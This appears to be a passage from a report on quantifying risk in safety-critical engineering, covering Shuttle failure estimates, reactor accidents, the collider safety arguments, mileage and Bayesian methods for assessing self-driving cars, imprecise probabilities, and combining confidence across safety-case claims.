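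The sociologist John Downer instead argues that airliners are reliable largely because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from long service, which reveals failures that no analysis predicted. If he is right, the same objectives would give much less assurance for a new kind of machine. Rushby similarly says that the relevance of past experience becomes unclear for new kinds of systems. The FAA also relies on service experience, and may accept without any calculation that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable if the manufacturer can show that the system closely resembles a proven one in design and operating conditions.

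Careful development and slow change could both have contributed to the safety record. The record does not show how much each contributed, because manufacturers have nearly always applied the software objectives together with backup systems, trained crews and accident investigations. It is therefore only weak evidence for using the objectives alone on a system without a long line of predecessors.

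Even in aviation, a long history may contain less relevant experience than it seems to. Authorities certified seven versions of the fuel software for G-VATL's family of aircraft between July 2002 and February 2005, so no version could build up many years of service before the next one arrived. MCAS was a modest addition to the 737 family, which had been in service for about fifty years, but pilots had almost no experience with the failure that Boeing assumed they would handle.

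## Risk estimates for the Space Shuttle and the Large Hadron Collider

In 1969 a NASA task group proposed that the Space Shuttle should protect its crew as well as a commercial jet protects its passengers. But the Shuttle had few predecessors, and before 1986 its managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of about a thousand over how often they would lose one. It flew 135 times, so anyone can now compare their estimates with what happened. Physicists have concluded that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, carries a negligible risk of destroying the Earth. Nobody can check that conclusion in the same way, because no one would survive the disaster to record it.

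### Where one in 100,000 came from

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

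The low figures were assumed rather than derived from flight records. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces them to studies that NASA needed before it could launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to the first study, other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the study objected that these figures included old motors, and decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Analysts working for the Air Force re-examined the data in 1983 and arrived at about 1 in 100.

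In its own 1985 study, NASA gave each type of failure a probability level. It rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints, similar to the failure that destroyed *Challenger*, at a level defined in a separate table as "remote", or 1 in 100,000. The number therefore came from a verbal judgement about one type of failure. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the actual risk was 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective", but a design objective is not evidence that the shuttle met it.

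The engineers' figure was closer to the historical record. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets, so the two sides disagreed about the reference class.

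One of the Shuttle's 270 boosters failed. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, there was a 24% chance of at least one failure. If it was 1 in 100, there was a 25% chance of no more than one. The count is therefore not enough to distinguish between these rates, and NASA also redesigned the boosters after the accident. But at 1 in 100,000, the chance of any failure was only about 0.3%.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite *Challenger* as a case where managers relied on numbers that understated their own ignorance. IEEE Spectrum blames NASA's distrust of probabilities, which left the agency without the data to estimate them. Both accounts can be right, since the managers' number was a judgement. The managers also justified accepting damaged seals by claiming a safety factor of three. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius on an earlier flight, and in an experiment a ring had failed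 only when cut to a depth of one radius. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied between flights.

NASA's distrust of risk estimates went back to the Apollo programme, when a contractor put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. The agency's administrator ended the work because he feared the effect of publishing such numbers. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, argues that ending the analysis allowed NASA to design a Shuttle with excessive risks, such as having no launch escape system. The Apollo estimate was probably far too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and if each had had a 5% chance, the probability of this would have been about one in ten million. Jones attributes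 Apollo's success to the great care people took because they knew the risk was high, so the estimate may have done some good even though it was inaccurate.

### What 135 flights showed

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing's heat protection, which failed during re-entry. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

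| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers before 1986 | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study for Galileo, 1988 (launch to release of the payload) | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| NASA's model, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 11 |
| NASA's estimate for a flight in 2011 | 1 in 90 | 1.5 |

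The 2009 figure comes from a detailed model to which almost 200 people contributed. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues give a 90% range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, and say that the estimate agrees well with the two losses in the first 129 flights. This agreement is weak confirmation, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible, at 90% confidence, with any rate between about 1 in 360 and 1 in 20, and because the modellers knew about both accidents.

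NASA later used the model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper report quoted by Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one. Either the early crews were fairly lucky or the later estimates are somewhat too high. If those estimates are right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten.

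Each calculation left something out. The managers' figure did not account for the failure record of other rockets. Feynman examined the boosters, engines and computers, but noted that nobody had made a similar study of the fuel tank or the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The tank and the orbiter were both involved in the loss of *Columbia*. The 2009 model excluded work on the ground and mission-specific activities such as spacewalks, and its ten largest risks included no software errors. Orr, who had tested the Shuttle's flight software, says his analysis helped get software errors added to the model. By 2011 they were the sixth-largest risk, at 1 in 4,400 per flight.

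### Hazards that nobody had listed

NASA's contractors listed the ways each part of the Shuttle's hardware could fail and how serious each failure would be. A risk model adds up the probabilities of the failures on such a list, so a failure that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total. Nobody can look up its frequency either, because nobody has recorded it as a separate kind of failure.

A software error found in September 1981, between the Shuttle's first and second flights, illustrates this problem better than the two accidents, since engineers had known about O-ring erosion and foam strikes for years. A crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all four main computers locked up, and a separate backup system took over. The four computers were running the same program, which could jump to the wrong instruction if the third engine failed about one second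 after the second. The program had contained the same error on the first flight. Feynman later judged the software checking to be of the highest quality, but according to Orr the program still contained more than 300 errors at the time of the *Challenger* accident.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a similar argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, although the evidence also supported theories that nobody thought of until later and that scientists then adopted. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position with some of their fundamental theories. An engineer who has ruled out every hazard on a list has the same problem, because the list may be incomplete.

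One reply is that past surprises are themselves data. Feynman used them this way for the Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of these failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second. Engineers had probably solved many of the problems, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on each mission, which gives:

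500 / 250,000 = 1 surprise in 500 engine-missions

The Shuttle had three engines and could safely abort a mission with two, and some failures would affect only one. Feynman therefore concluded that, because of unknown problems alone, the probability of the engines causing a mission to fail could not be put below 1 in 500. Managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines.

His figure assumes that the engines would continue to improve. If serious failures had continued at the rate of the second half, there would have been six in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 83 engine-missions. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk to the Shuttle as a whole hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and then fell in steps after the accidents had shown NASA what to fix.

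A record of surprises can give a rough rate for unknown hazards as a group, without identifying any of them. It is less informative about how bad the next surprise will be, and a completely new machine has no such record.

### Reactor accidents against the record

Nuclear power has a longer record. In 1975 the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the expected number of core-melt accidents was about 0.7. There had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. If the estimate applied to all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

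Analysts disagree about how to count reactor accidents. Counting three accidents gives a rate of 1 in 4,800 reactor-years, while counting five damaged cores gives 1 in 2,900. In 2012 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry left out Three Mile Island, because it released little radioactivity, and counted Fukushima three times. They got about 1 in 3,600, which they rounded to 1 in 5,000. Other analysts would exclude Chernobyl because of its unusual design, or include partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

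Counting Fukushima as three meltdowns is reasonable when estimating how many cores melt, but the three are not independent evidence, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all of them. The comparison with the 1975 estimate is also rough, since that study modelled only two American reactors. Even so, the record makes it hard to believe that 1 in 20,000 was right for the world's reactors as a whole.

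### The safety argument for the collider

Physicists could not wait for a comparable record at the LHC, so they looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with more energy than any accelerator can produce. The Moon and the stars are still there, which suggests such collisions are harmless. But anything a cosmic ray creates usually flies off at high speed, whereas head-on collisions in an accelerator can leave slow debris that stays in the Earth.

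One fear was that an accelerator could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the LHC, physicists studied this risk for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. They calculated how many strangelets cosmic rays might create in space and how many would end up in stars, which would then explode. Because astronomers see relatively few exploding stars, the physicists concluded that the probability of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

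Another fear was that the LHC could create a tiny black hole. Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered with three arguments, which Ord and colleagues describe as successive lines of defence:

- Several physical theories imply that the black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
- If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes created by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so its survival would be evidence that they are harmless.
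- If it were stable and had no charge, it might take longer to consume the Earth than the planet would naturally last. If it worked faster, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability but concluded that the black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

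Safe operation cannot confirm such figures. RHIC would have to run for about 1.5 billion years without a disaster to support even the strangelet bound at 95% confidence. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival alone is not enough to show that such disasters are rare, because anyone able to consider the evidence must live on a planet that has survived. They used the times at which planets form to correct for this, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the original argument.

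### Three ways for the argument to fail

The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ applies only if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues therefore add the risk from a flawed argument, as in the valve example, and look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculations.

A theory can be inadequate. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it. A model can be inadequate even when the theory is good. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A calculation can also be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

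Ord and colleagues require a theory or model to be accurate enough for the question, not exactly true. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is accurate enough for many purposes, although physicists have replaced it.

Ord and colleagues base their estimate of calculation errors on hospital drug doses, which staff get wrong about 1–2% of the time. They assume that risk analysts do better and suggest an error rate of 10⁻³ for each simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying mistakes.

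The strangelet argument needs about 30 steps. If each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of an error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say that this "would easily overshadow the risk estimate", but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.3% is the chance of an error, and most errors would not mean that the Earth was in danger. The last column below shows how likely a disaster would have to be, given a flawed argument, for the doubt to add as much risk as the calculated bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹:

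| Chance of error | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster given a flaw that would add 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ in each of 30 steps | 3% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ in each of 30 steps | 0.3% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ in a single step | 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

If an assessor puts the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument at one in a thousand, doubt about the argument adds about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk in the middle row, so the assessor should largely ignore the calculated bound. An assessor who puts that chance at one in a billion can largely ignore the doubt.

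### Whether anyone can supply the missing numbers

Ord and colleagues treat the adjusted retraction rate described earlier, at least 1 paper in 1,000, as a lower limit for serious flaws, since journals retract papers only when someone notices a flaw. But that rate could be too high for the collider arguments, because physicists examined them much more closely than readers examine most papers. A retracted paper may also have reached a true conclusion.

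Safety arguments for accelerators would be a more relevant reference class, but there are only a few. At least one, the argument for RHIC, had a flaw that experts missed for years. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound on the risk was still about 2,000 times lower than the original. Neither reference class shows how often flaws conceal a real danger, which an assessor needs to know.

The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is even harder to estimate. One way is to estimate how likely disaster would seem without the argument. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the accelerator would have to produce a clump of it, and the clump would have to be negatively charged and react readily with its surroundings. If each of these four conditions has a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 10⁻⁸. If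 each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 10⁻⁴. Physicists disagree widely about the properties of strange matter, so both estimates would be guesses.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculate how low the chance of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed, rather than choosing a value for it. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 10⁻⁴, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word. A defender of the LHC would have to justify a value below 0.15%, though the calculation does not show that the true value is higher. A limit of one expected death would make the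 requirement a thousand times stricter.

### Whether every risk becomes large

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid everything, even though it lets a small chance of error outweigh a careful calculation. They say nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The method also makes little difference to larger risks. An extra 0.001% doubles a risk of 0.001% but hardly changes a risk of 10%.

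This reply works less well for a new experiment, because people can describe how running it might cause a disaster but have no comparable account of how cancelling it might. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related objection called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone claims a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify a ban. Part of its reply is that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but that does not answer the objection for the LHC.

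The formula limits the added risk to at most the chance that the argument is flawed, but the assessor still has to judge how far below this limit the risk lies. Someone who, out of modesty, assigns every imaginable disaster a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ must give 1,000 separate disasters a combined probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, even without evidence for any of them. Very small probabilities can be well founded when the process is understood, as in a lottery.

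Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose a report puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, their method raises it to 10⁻⁶, and there is a 90% chance that the report's figure should stand. The weighted average is still about 10⁻⁷. By the same arithmetic, an assessor who sees a 1% chance that a critic is right to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 should estimate the risk at 10⁻⁵ or more. The average depends mainly on the highest figure the assessor takes seriously, so that figure needs the closest examination.

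Ord and colleagues recommend asking independent teams to repeat the calculations and assigning some experts to argue that the danger is real. Both steps can reveal errors even if nobody can agree on a number. The second and third arguments about black holes are not fully independent, because both rely on the assumption that cosmic rays would create the same kind of black holes as the LHC. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments are weaker.

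## Self-driving cars and the use of ranges instead of single probabilities

Self-driving cars, unlike the LHC, have accidents that people can count. A company that claims its cars are safer than human drivers can test the claim by driving them. Testing it for fatal accidents requires driving an enormous distance, so assessors also want to use what they knew about the car before it went on the road. They can rarely express that knowledge as an exact probability for every possible accident rate, and some statisticians let them state a range instead.

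### How far a fleet has to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The calculation is the same as for failure-free tests of a reactor's software. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the company would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

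Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed the rider, according to an Arizona news report, *Data*. One death raises the distance needed at 95% confidence to about 435 million miles. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless, so excluding this death would make the comparison unfair.

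Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clear answer. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a total of 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, but human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance, so a few doubtful cases could not reverse the result.

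The results vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers.

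None of these figures settles the question about deaths, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about the car before its first mile. But its developers have already tested it in simulators, and may have added a simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include this knowledge using conservative Bayesian inference.

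Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible death rate. When deaths are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. In the conservative version, the assessor states only part of a prior, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this value". Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Any other prior that fits would make the assessor at least as confident.

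In Zhao and colleagues' example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate (ε) of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before the car goes on the road, the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. The assessor needs to show only that the car is no worse than human drivers, whose death rate (p) is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

The assessor has not said where the other 10% of belief lies. If it lay on very dangerous cars, a short drive without a death would almost rule them out. The worst case puts all of it just above the human rate, because those cars fail the claim but are the hardest to tell apart from good ones. It also puts the 90% exactly at the goal, since any safer car would be more likely to complete the drive without a death. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence and the car drives n miles without a death, then:

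Confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 69 million miles, a car at the goal has a 99% chance of having had no deaths, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Multiplying these by the prior beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. The first is 95% of the total, so 69 million miles are enough for 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. The first and third rows below are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the others follow from the same formula:

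| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The assessor's initial confidence affects the required mileage far more than the exact safety goal does. If the developers had aimed for a car 20 times safer than human drivers instead of 100 times, the requirement would rise only from 69 million miles to about 72 million. But an assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car meets the goal would require no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. This again requires choosing a reference class, and there are few comparable cars to count.

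In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend the same method for aircraft software. If an assessor is already highly confident that the software has no critical faults, and it then runs for some time without failing, the assessor can expect it to run for about ten times as long again without failing. A manufacturer could therefore start with a few aircraft and add more as their record grew. If the prior confidence is 95%, the worst-case chance that the software runs for the longer period without failing is about 96%. That chance was already at least 95% before the test, so nearly all the assurance comes from the prior.

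### Where the worst case gives surprising results

No amount of safe driving can show that the car is better than the developers' goal. The assessor has said nothing about rates below that goal, so in the worst case the car's rate is exactly the goal.

After a single death, the assessor with 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles to support the original claim by Zhao and colleagues' method, more than 20 times as many as before. The assessor also has to state the lowest death rate that any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail, and Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a death, the worst case puts the 90% at this limit instead of at the goal. A car that safe would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones.

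Evidence from one city may also be of little use in another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, which is enough to meet the requirement there, and the assessor is 80% confident that it is at least as safe in city B. Zhao and colleagues find that it must still drive about 170 million miles in city B. It would need 19 million if the assessor were 99% confident, and none if the assessor were certain. At 80% confidence, city B needs more miles than city A did because the assessor started out 90% confident that the car met the goal in city A, but has only compared city B with city A. That comparison leaves a 20% chance that the car is less safe in city B, and the worst case assumes that its death rate there would then be just above the human rate.

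More safe driving in city A can increase the number of safe miles required in city B. By the paper's formula, increasing city A's record from half a billion to 10 billion miles raises the requirement for city B from about 160 million to 260 million. A record that long is most likely if the car is far safer in city A than the developers intended, and the worst case assumes that such a car is dangerous in city B. The same calculations apply when a company updates its software, with the old version in place of city A and the new one in place of city B.

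An assessor who tries to be cautious without the full calculation can end up too optimistic, because the prior that gives the highest average death rate differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a limit. After 10 million safe miles, the prior with the highest average death rate puts the 10% of doubt on a rate of about one death per 10 million miles, which those miles have made less likely. Someone who used this prior to judge the claim about human drivers would get 96% confidence and accept the car, although the correct worst case is 91%.

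### Sets of probabilities

Conservative Bayesian inference is one use of a more general theory, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A credal set contains every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open. A claim's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. In de Finetti's bets, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy a bet on the claim, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. Walley allows a gap between the two prices, as long as no combination of the person's bets is certain to lose money.

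In the example above, the probability that the car is no worse than human drivers is initially between 0.90 and 1. After 69 million safe miles, it is between 0.95 and 1. The upper end stays at 1 because the 10% of the initial probability left unspecified might all lie between the developers' goal and the human rate, where the claim is still true. Zhao and colleagues report only the lower end.

A related theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer assigns belief to groups of possibilities as well as to single ones. Suppose a reviewer who is reliable 90% of the time says that a specification is right. The theory assigns 0.9 to "right" and the remaining 0.1 to "right or wrong", because an unreliable reviewer's statement is no evidence either way. The range for "right" is then 0.9 to 1. Dempster's rule for combining independent sources discards the cases where the sources contradict each other,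 which can give strange results. If one investigator is 99% sure that a sensor caused a crash, another is 99% sure that the brakes did, and both assign the remaining 1% to the map, the combined belief that the map caused the crash is 100%. Some methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, discussed later, use this theory.

### Choosing when the probability is a range

Suppose a car's backup system is a small verified program that stops the car when an obstacle is too close. An assessor puts the probability that its specification is right between 0.90 and 0.999. If a wrong specification makes the program fail on one demand in ten, the probability of failure from this cause is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². A regulator can accept the program if the limit is 2 × 10⁻² and refuse it if the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the limit is 10⁻³, it falls inside the range, and the regulator can't decide from the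 range alone.

A cautious regulator would then use the worse end of the range, 0.90, and refuse. The 0.999 has no effect on that decision, so the assessor could have stated 0.90 alone. The full range still shows that better evidence about the specification could change the decision.

Choices between several options need a more detailed rule. Suppose an undetected error in the specification would cost the company $100 million. A full review costs $1 million and finds every error, while a quick one costs $0.8 million and finds 70% of them. The company could also remove the problem by redesigning the system for $12 million.

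| Option | Expected cost if the chance of an error is 0.1% | Expected cost if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| Quick review | $0.83 million | $3.8 million |
| Full review | $1 million | $1 million |
| Redesign | $12 million | $12 million |

Gamma-maximin, the most cautious rule, compares the worst figure for each option and chooses the full review. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. That permits the full review and also an immediate launch, which is cheapest if the chance of an error is below 1%. Walley's own rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It therefore also permits the quick review, which is never the cheapest of the four but is cheaper than each of the others at some probability. All three rules exclude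 the redesign, but the choice among the remaining options depends on the rule as well as the evidence.

### Two refusals and a test nobody wants to see

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges permit bad sequences of choices. His argument applies to the specification's range of 0.90 to 0.999. Suppose ticket A costs $95 and pays $100 if the specification is right, while ticket B costs $4 and pays $100 if it is wrong. Buying both costs $99 and guarantees $100. But a cautious assessor refuses A, which may be worth only $90, and then B, which may be worth only 10 cents, even knowing from the start that both would be offered. Someone with a single probability that the specification is right would buy A if that probability were above 0.95 and B if it were below 0.96, and so would never refuse both.

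The company could make a similar mistake under Levi's or Walley's rule. Suppose the launch is worth $5 million, apart from the cost of any error. The managers first decide against a full review because the chance of an error may be only 0.1%, then cancel the launch because it may be 10%. They end up with nothing, although a review followed by a launch would have earned $4 million for certain. Skipping the review makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 1%, and cancelling the launch only if it is above 5%.

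Defenders of ranges reply that people should choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it. Elga objects that someone who has refused ticket A faces the same choice about ticket B as a person who never saw A, so the earlier refusal should make no difference. This is a serious difficulty for an individual bettor, but a regulator can largely avoid it by requiring the company to compare all combinations of review and launch before making the first decision, since the options are usually known by then.

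Another objection concerns dilation, in which learning the result of a test widens a range whatever the result is. Suppose an assessor thinks a car is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and tests it in a simulator that is right with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If the car passes, the probability that it is safe equals the simulator's accuracy, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the car fails, the range is the same. Before the test, the assessor would pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car is safe. After either result, the ticket may be worth only $10, so a cautious assessor would no longer pay $40 for it and might therefore prefer not to see the result.

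The wider range is a defensible description of the evidence, since a verdict from a simulator of unknown accuracy is hard to interpret. But much of the problem comes from including simulators that are usually wrong. If the accuracy is at least 0.5, a pass gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9, and the assessor would still buy the ticket. Zhao and colleagues likewise excluded priors that seemed generally unreasonable when they applied conservative Bayesian inference to the probability of perfection. However, the assessor has to judge what to exclude, and the result is only as cautious as that judgement.

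### The end points and what lies outside them

An assessor who cannot justify 0.95 as the probability that a specification is right may find it just as hard to justify a range that starts at 0.90. The usual reply is that an end point only has to be conservative, and that a modest one needs less evidence. About 30 comparable specifications without a dangerous error would support a lower end of 0.90 at 95% confidence, while 0.999 would need about 3,000.

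The reply works less well for limits that seem too extreme to matter. In the calculation after one death, the lowest possible death rate was 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Raising that limit to 10⁻¹² reduces the distance needed from about 1.6 billion miles to 0.9 billion, and few assessors could say which limit is right.

A range also covers only the possibilities that someone has included. Zhao and colleagues search through every prior that fits the assessor's statement, but they always assume that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. Later work examines these assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses independence, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses how well the recorded driving represents real use.

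Waymo's freeway driving shows why the second assumption matters. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The record on city streets may still be accurate, but a range calculated from it would not apply to construction zones on freeways.

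An assessor can allow for this, as with the gas valve, by adding a probability that the model does not apply. If that probability is 5%, and the assessor assumes the worst in that case, the guaranteed confidence after 69 million safe miles falls from 95% to about 90%, the same as before the car had driven. Evidence to reduce the 5% would have to come from outside those streets, such as how often the company's cars have had unexpected problems on new kinds of road.

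## Methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument, and how they fared in tests

The calculations for self-driving cars dealt with one claim at a time, such as a limit on the rate of fatal accidents. A full safety case can contain hundreds of claims, each with its own evidence and doubts. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed methods that combine these doubts into one figure for confidence in the whole argument. Two NASA researchers examined twelve of them in 2016 and found that nine could give implausible results.

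### How the numbers reach the top claim

A safety case is usually a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, supporting subclaims below it, and evidence at the bottom. An assessor gives each item of evidence a number for how well it supports the claim above it. A rule then combines these numbers, level by level, into a number for the top claim.

For the gas valve, the top claim might rest on three subclaims: the specification is right, the proof is valid, and the equipment behaves as the model describes. An assessor might be 98%, 99.9% and 97% confident in them. Three simple rules give these results:

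| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.97 | 95.0% |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.02 + 0.001 + 0.03) | 94.9% |
| Average with equal weights | (0.98 + 0.999 + 0.97) / 3 | 98.3% |

If the three subclaims are independent, the product is the probability that all of them are true. The sum of doubts gives the lowest value this probability can have, however the subclaims depend on each other. The average is higher than the assessor's confidence in the equipment, so it cannot be the probability that all three are true.

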